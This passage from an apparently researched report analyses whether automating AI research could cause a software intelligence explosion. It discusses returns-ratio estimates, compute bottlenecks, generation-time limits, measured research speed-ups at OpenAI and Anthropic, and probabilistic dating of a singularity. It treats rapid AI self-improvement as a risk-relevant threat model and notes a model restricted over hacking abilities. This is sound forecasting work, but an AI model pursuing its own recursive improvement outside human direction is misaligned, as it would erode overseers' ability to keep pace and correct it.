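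### Harder ideas in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that new ideas take increasing research effort to find. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research comes from this paper, which also found that research productivity had fallen in agriculture and drug development.

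That fall is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because the returns ratio for chips was high. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. The returns ratio was therefore about 5, meaning that chips improved much faster than the difficulty of research rose. Chip progress still didn't explode, because the added research effort came from hiring more people, not from better chips.

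This figure needs correcting before anyone compares it with AI, because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that *r* is lower if only the number of researchers grows. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

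Bloom and his co-authors' estimates imply a returns ratio of only about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. Since the ratio can differ more than tenfold between chips and the whole economy, we can't assume that AI research has the same ratio as some other field.

### Estimates for AI research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate of AI software progress with the growth of research effort. They measured progress by efficiency gains in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and effort by the number of human researchers. Software probably improved faster than effort grew, which implies a returns ratio above 1.

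Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges were much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last range, which is for language models, is entirely above 1. Averaging the central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, for a returns ratio of 1.39.

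Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. This count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. If the number of these outside contributors grew more slowly than the number of people in the field, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate, whereas faster growth would make it lower.

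The estimates are also an imperfect measure of progress. They track how much less computing it takes to train a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much computing a finished model uses. Nobody knows whether research has the same returns for training models as for running them.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting papers by dividing the growth rate of software quality directly by the growth rate of effort. They estimate that leading companies have roughly tripled both their staff and their computing for experiments each year. Software also improved about threefold a year by the estimate they use, which gives a returns ratio of 1. But estimates of software progress differ so much that the same calculation can give very different answers:

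| Estimated improvement in software | Gain per year | Returns ratio if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

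The first two rows also show that progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore have been possible only because companies kept building larger computers. If their computing stopped growing, software would improve more slowly, and *r* would be lower than the historical record suggests.

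Other omissions could make the true value higher. Most estimates count only gains in initial training, although developers also improve models afterwards and give them better tools. Overall, the evidence slightly favours a returns ratio above 1 if AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, but it doesn't rule out a value below 1.

### Why λ is surprisingly high

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives 1 as the usual upper limit, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Justifying a higher value would require explaining why AI researchers help one another enough to outweigh this duplication.

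A simpler explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from computing power. Each researcher had more computing power as the field grew, so effort rose faster than the number of authors. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two influences are hard to separate.

When software quality and effort both grow at steady rates, the data determine only *r*, the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ usually implies a lower β. If we reduce λ to 1 and keep *r* at 1.39, β falls to 0.72 and the loop still accelerates, though more slowly. If we instead leave β at 1.01, *r* falls to 0.99 and the explosion disappears, but it would be inconsistent to change λ alone. However, if the high λ comes from leaving out computing power, *r* is probably too high as well, because effort grew faster than the estimates assume.

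### What the returns ratio would mean in practice

Chan and colleagues start their projection from an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The table below uses the same starting point and sets β to 1, so λ equals *r*.

| Returns ratio | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years |
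| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 1.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so the same chips could run a thousand times as many researchers. With a returns ratio of 1.4, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would take five more weeks.

With their own averages, λ − β is 0.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, *A* reaches infinity after 19 months, so the equation must fail by then, and it may already be inaccurate at 17 months.

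Chan and colleagues don't expect growth to become infinite. However many researchers there are, they have to solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. The returns ratio must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, not on software that doubles within months.

The table also leaves out an important effect. The research workforce could suddenly become much larger when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and in tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million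 to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

This jump means that AI could improve very quickly even if *r* is below 1. Suppose automation initially makes progress ten times as fast, and *r* is 0.8 from then on. Progress would slow with each doubling, but software would improve 100,000-fold before the pace fell back to today's. The first doubling would take about two weeks. The whole improvement would take 27 months, compared with more than six years at today's pace.

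Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their estimate depends on their judgement of the size of this first jump, the returns ratio and the distance to the limits of efficiency, none of which anyone has measured well.

### More researchers or better ones?

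The equation treats a doubling of *A* as a doubling of the workforce, but more copies of an AI aren't the same as a better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the equation implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

The paper instead separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing, and increasing it is like adding more automated researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A company may gain little from doubling the number of copies of an AI if none of them can choose a promising experiment, but a new model that can choose one might remove that obstacle.

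Ord writes that models in which *A* stands for efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks they may underestimate how fast AI could improve, because automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This would speed up progress only if greater intelligence is achievable with a reasonable amount of resources, and current estimates of *r* provide little evidence about that.

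### While people still do part of the work

Until AI can do all the research, doubling software quality less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much it would have to increase research effort for progress to speed up without further growth in staff or computing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Doubling software quality raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, those points must together double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

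Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that recent models raised productivity by 9% per point. They started from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The benefit was unclear when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration over this period. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and if it passes 15%, an acceleration could start before AI does all the research.

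### Feedback from chips and the economy

Progress outside AI research could also help software improve faster. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more automated researchers. The wealth this creates can pay for more of both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector can help research in the others. It finds that growth can accelerate even when no feedback loop is strong enough on its own.

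Suppose, for example, that doubling software quality multiplies software's absolute rate of improvement by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Software is then twice as good but improves less than twice as fast, so its percentage growth falls. Now suppose that doubling chip quality multiplies software's rate of improvement by another 2^0.3, and that the same two effects apply to chips. If both double in quality, each improves 2^1.1, or 2.14, times as fast. This is more than twice as fast, so percentage growth in the combined loop rises.

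In the general model, a matrix, or table of numbers, lists the strength of every such connection. For example, a larger economy can invest more money in research. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, is above 1.

In their simulation, which they call simple, *A* reaches infinity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, and takes its other numbers from trends in AI progress. The six years start from an economy in which AI already does all software research, so adding them to 2026 doesn't give a date for the singularity. The result does show that software research might explode with help from other sectors even if its own returns ratio is slightly below 1.

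They also find that tasks AI can't yet do needn't prevent explosive growth, as long as AI learns them quickly enough. Someone who expects a few tasks to remain beyond AI indefinitely will therefore not find the simulation persuasive.

Improvements can also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that research organisations can sustain an acceleration by sharing improvements, even if none of them could sustain it alone. Hanson expected small insights to come from a large community, and on this finding such a community could have an intelligence explosion that no single member controls.

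Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The probability is higher for the slower loops.

### Why each round takes time

The equation so far treats progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. The time each round takes is called the generation time. Ord shows that no finite-time singularity can occur unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

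He starts from the rule d*A*/d*t* = *A*², which reaches infinity at a finite date if progress is continuous. If the same rule applies once in each round, the next value of *A* is *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

Each value is roughly the square of the one before, so the number of digits about doubles each time. This double-exponential growth is faster than any exponential. But if every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, so *A* is still finite at every date.

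A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds within a finite time. Hutter repeats an argument about faster and faster computers that meets this condition by making each round half as long as the one before. Ord traces a version of it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. But rounds can also shrink too slowly to meet the condition. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date.

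When the rounds do shrink fast enough, even tiny gains can produce a singularity. *A* could rise by only 1 each round and still become infinite, because there would be infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord shows that, in general, a singularity occurs exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The speed of the rounds therefore matters more than the size of each gain.

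A true singularity requires ever-shorter rounds of improvement, which makes it much less plausible than the returns ratio alone suggests. According to Ord, the generation time ranges from seconds for changing the program that directs a model's work, to months for training a new model, to decades for replacing the main chip-printing technology. The quickest loops can improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of useful changes unless the slower parts also advanced. Researchers might make training faster, as Forethought suggests, but it's hard to see how training could take almost no time.

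*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result while keeping progress continuous. In its model, the research workforce depends on earlier software, because developers need time to deploy improvements, while the difficulty of research depends on the quality of current software. Any fixed delay then prevents *A* from reaching infinity, even if *r* is far above 1.

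If the delay is three months, for example, the software that developers already have determines the size of the workforce for the next three months. A finite workforce can make only finite progress in that time. The same reasoning applies to each later three-month period, so *A* is finite at every date. Li and colleagues prove the same for a version in which discoveries arrive at random times.

The proof holds only if there is a delay before each improvement helps researchers. An AI that changed its own working methods as it went along could avoid this delay, though Ord would count even this as a round that takes some time.

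### Fast growth without a singularity

A delay can prevent a singularity and still allow growth so fast that, for anyone trying to prepare, it would hardly differ from one. In Li and colleagues' model, with a three-month delay and a returns ratio of 1.39, the number of digits in *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was a million times as good as at the start would be about a trillion times as good as at the start half a year later, unless it reached a limit first.

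Li and colleagues also calculate what would happen if companies moved some of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety. In the version without a delay, moving a fixed share only postpones the singularity. Moving half makes it take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. The share would have to keep rising to slow growth to an exponential, reaching 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

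Ord expects a less extreme path, in which AI progress is roughly exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, each round gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, if each round still multiplies *A* by the same factor. Progress then levels off as software approaches its limits. Hanson's growth modes have a similar shape, with a period of acceleration between two steady rates.

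Accelerating growth would therefore not prove that a singularity is approaching. If AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would still be finite at every date.

Each round could also bring a large gain even if the rounds are slow. If each round took three months and made software ten times as good, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year. Ord points out that even a fixed tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since governments and safety researchers might still work at their old pace.

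## What slows automated research, and what speed-ups have been measured?

An AI researcher that thinks of a better way to train models still has to test it, usually by training a model on expensive chips. Research effort therefore combines labour, meaning the work of people and AI researchers, with computing power for experiments, although the research equation treats it as a single quantity. Better software can multiply the labour within weeks, but a company has to buy more chips to double the number it has.

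### When experiments run short

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, who each produce one idea a month, and enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. One idea in ten works, so the company makes ten improvements a month. It then adds 900 AI researchers who are just as good. All 1,000 researchers together produce 1,000 ideas a month, but the company can test only 100 of them. If it picks these at random, it still makes ten improvements a month.

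The extra researchers could replace some experiments with thought by choosing better ideas to test. If they compare ideas and discard the weak ones, perhaps half of those they test will work, and the company will make 50 improvements a month. But even if every tested idea worked, the company couldn't make more than 100 improvements a month, however many researchers it had, unless they found a way to run each test with fewer resources.

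Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies use about σ% more computing per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. If labour *L* and computing *K* start out equally important, the standard formula for research effort is

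*E* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes √(*KL*). The table shows research effort when labour grows and computing stays at 1.

| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion still only requires the returns ratio *r* to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* is multiplied by labour's weight in research effort. With a weight of 0.55, for example, the earlier average estimate of 1.39 falls to 0.76, and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed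 number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so changes in the companies' spending should show how readily they substitute computing for workers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing by the number of calculations, and a value that high makes an explosion possible. Their estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

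The estimates differ because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as many calculations, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as calculations became cheaper, which is what companies do when computing can replace something else. But large experiments became more expensive over the same period, and companies spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive when they can't manage without it.

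Neither estimate is reliable, and both rest on only 27 observations. A news report put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, and Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if its equation were right.

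One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also lets experiments use less computing. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, and perhaps twice as many AI researchers. If both double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and an explosion again requires only that *r* exceed 1. The reply fails if researchers must always experiment near the scale of the largest models and those models keep using all the computing available. A company could avoid this by holding its best model's ability fixed for a while and reducing the computing needed to run it. It would get a very large workforce first and more intelligent models later.

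The spending data also can't show the effect of better researchers. Companies in those years could hire more people, but not people who thought ten times as fast or who could predict the result of a huge experiment from a tiny one. An AI that made such predictions well would reduce the need for large experiments, so σ could be higher for better researchers than for more researchers.

### How much faster must researchers get?

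Estimates differ on how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, guessed about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives about five times. Anthropic had estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

Kwa's figure matches a simple rule, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

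software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

This is the σ = 1 case. If computing stays fixed, progress doubles when labour rises 3.5-fold, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. A tenfold speed-up would require about 64 times as much labour. With exponents fitted to the other estimates, it would require about 210 times as much using Redwood Research's estimate and 210,000 times as much using Anthropic's. The three estimates define productivity slightly differently, but the choice among them matters far more than whether AI currently makes researchers two or four times as productive.

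Kwa tried to infer researchers' productivity from how much code they produce. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. If the amount of code more than doubles, researchers must have found useful ways to put more code into each project, or much of the new code must be worth less than the old. According to METR's note, the new code might be worth less for two reasons. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, and researchers may be writing programs that nobody would previously have bothered with, "because vibe coding is fun".

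### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its staff worked.

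An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves, so the 3.1 figure doesn't measure how much human work the agents' time was worth. If each agent-workday were worth a day of human work, OpenAI's research labour would have grown 4.1-fold and, by Greenblatt's rule, progress would be 2.2 times as fast. If each were worth a tenth of a human day, progress would be 16% faster.

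OpenAI's other figures have similar gaps. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. The most concrete sign of time saved is that researchers now ask one another for less help. Posts to an internal support channel fell, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

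OpenAI's figures also include indirect evidence that computing is scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59% fewer chips for experiments on Astra-class models. But other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had experiments waiting for chips. The figures don't show how useful those experiments were.

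OpenAI published a second set of figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents averaged 5.7 workdays of running time per researcher per day in October. They completed tasks without human intervention more often than in March:

| Time a person would need | Completed in March | Completed in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
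| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of this improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If a project needs both kinds of work, the agents' weaker ability delays the whole project.

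### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates, because an agent can lead a quarter of the work and still fail at most of the hard tasks it tries.

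A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

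These scores come from tasks with clear right answers, and nobody knows how closely they track messier work. Outsiders also can't check METR's full reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the assessment is the strongest measurement of a research speed-up so far, because it measures what the research produced rather than how busy the agents were.

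The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. People who see only the public models could reasonably conclude that one model was unusually good and that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

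Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In August the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress at twice the earlier pace counts as a "dramatic acceleration" if AI plausibly caused it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed this threshold.

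### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4-fold figure for all developers.

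Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments, separate from the computing it uses to train the models it sells. If labour and research computing both double, progress also doubles by Greenblatt's rule, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. The company may have bought the chips because of AI, but a loop that needs new chips at every step can go only as fast as the company can obtain them, so it isn't a software explosion.

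A change of this size has happened before without automated research. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts just before that change, so the new acceleration comes on top of it. But the earlier acceleration shows that a single new training method can double the pace of improvement, and part of the recent speed-up could have a similar cause.

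A randomised experiment would separate these causes, and the best-known one suggests that impressions of a speed-up can be wrong. In early 2025 METR gave software developers tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but its later data are weak. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once.

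In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the trial from the same period, although the two covered different people and tasks. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates. Respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, with a median of three times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value.

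### What AI researchers expect to run short

Interviews can show where researchers expect a speed-up to stall, though they can't measure one. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Some of the eleven thought building more computers would solve the problem, while others saw physical limits that could prevent an intelligence explosion.

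Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find coming up with good ideas harder. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy and recognising the good ones would be the obstacle. One doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell in advance which ideas will matter.

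Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and one researcher said that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for companies. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and didn't choose them at random, so these proportions don't represent AI researchers in general.

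AI has moved closer to some of the milestones the researchers named. Several were watching the length of tasks AI could do by itself, which they put at one or two hours, and one expected it to reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. By 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which amounts to at least three of those doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 16 hours as near the limit of what METR could measure.

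It is less clear how much of an obstacle ideas remain. In November interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic researchers saw signs that it might soon.

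### 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, AI has produced results faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, with almost no human labour per attempt.

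The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument that other work depended on. The Rundown AI found in the project's revision history that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts that day. The episode shows how one mistake can spread when new results build on others that nobody has checked.

The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Checking those papers takes almost no effort. The other 400 or so need human readers. If each took a mathematician one week, checking them all would take one person about eight years, and the model could produce another batch long before then.

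AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker for its most important results, so checking them uses the same scarce chips as the rest of the research. The release is strong evidence that AI can multiply the supply of correct new results when checking them takes little compute, but much weaker evidence that AI research will speed up by as much.

### The wider economy

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). If growth continued at that rate, output would double in about 16 years. But part of the growth came from spending on AI. Building data centres adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not the computers inside later prove useful.

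Output per hour of work is a better measure of whether AI is making the economy more productive. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it grew 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate near the bottom of the range for the previous two years. Growth may have been lower without AI, but these data show no general acceleration.

AI could easily raise productivity in the laboratories before it does so across the economy. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of people, so even a large rise in their productivity barely changes the national average until other companies adopt the better models.

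### What each side should expect to see

Unremarkable productivity figures don't count against Yudkowsky's view, because he never expected ordinary output to give much warning, but people who think AI is overrated predict the same figures. A better test is whether progress speeds up abruptly as the last human tasks in AI research are automated, as he would expect.

The research figures better fit the gradual build-up that Christiano expects, because Anthropic's models have improved faster while people still choose the directions and supervise the work. But he also expects large economic effects before the most extreme progress, and even US growth of 4.3% is far below the 19% a year needed for his four-year doubling.

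Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks implies that faster coding will leave researchers waiting for the slower parts of their work. OpenAI's uneven success rates and fully used chips fit that argument. A sustained doubling of the pace of progress would be harder for him to explain, unless most of it came from extra computing power, as Tadepalli suggests.

The most useful measurement would therefore be progress per unit of research computing. If a company's models kept improving faster while it held that computing constant, labour would be replacing experiments. Companies rarely hold it constant, but how they divide it is also evidence, because the same chips can run AI researchers or experiments. If AI did all the labour under Greenblatt's rule, the best division would give 55% of the chips to AI researchers, however good they became. Better AI researchers should lead companies to move chips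 towards experiments if labour and experiments are complements, and towards AI researchers if they are substitutes. This test works only if better software doesn't reduce the computing that experiments need at the same rate.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they allocate computing power, how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes on equipment. It suggests confidential reports to governments for figures that companies won't publish. It also proposes randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI, which could show whether AI speeds up research as a whole or only the coding.

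Tests of research judgement need questions whose answers aren't already in a model's training data. In a "shadow evaluation", researchers give an AI a question from their own unpublished work and grade its attempt against what they found. If AI were good at choosing experiments as well as running them, it would remove the obstacle that many of the interviewed researchers considered the hardest.

Benchmarks may soon be unable to settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's models already reach the top scores on many of the tests behind METR's estimate. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace can't show whether the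 acceleration compounds. If it does, the pace should double again, and sooner than the first time. If AI has mainly taken over writing code, the pace should level off at around twice what it was until companies get more chips or AI takes over another part of the research.

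## How precisely could a singularity be dated in advance?

Even if the acceleration at AI companies compounds and leads to an explosion, its date would be uncertain, because nobody knows when researchers, human or automated, will have their next good idea. In October 2026 Li and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty this adds, using a version of the research equation in which improvements arrive at random.

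### When ideas arrive at random

In their model, progress comes in separate improvements, each of which multiplies software quality, *A*, by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random but gets shorter on average as *A* rises. With Chan and colleagues' averages for λ and β, each doubling of *A* cuts the average wait by 24%.

The waits between improvements vary widely. If the average is 4.5 months, the next improvement has a 20% chance of coming within one month and a 14% chance of taking more than nine.

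This randomness doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, which still depends only on whether *r* is above 1. But the date is now a range, and its width depends on how large each improvement is. In every row of the table, software starts at the same average growth rate, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement adds | Average time to explosion | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
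|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

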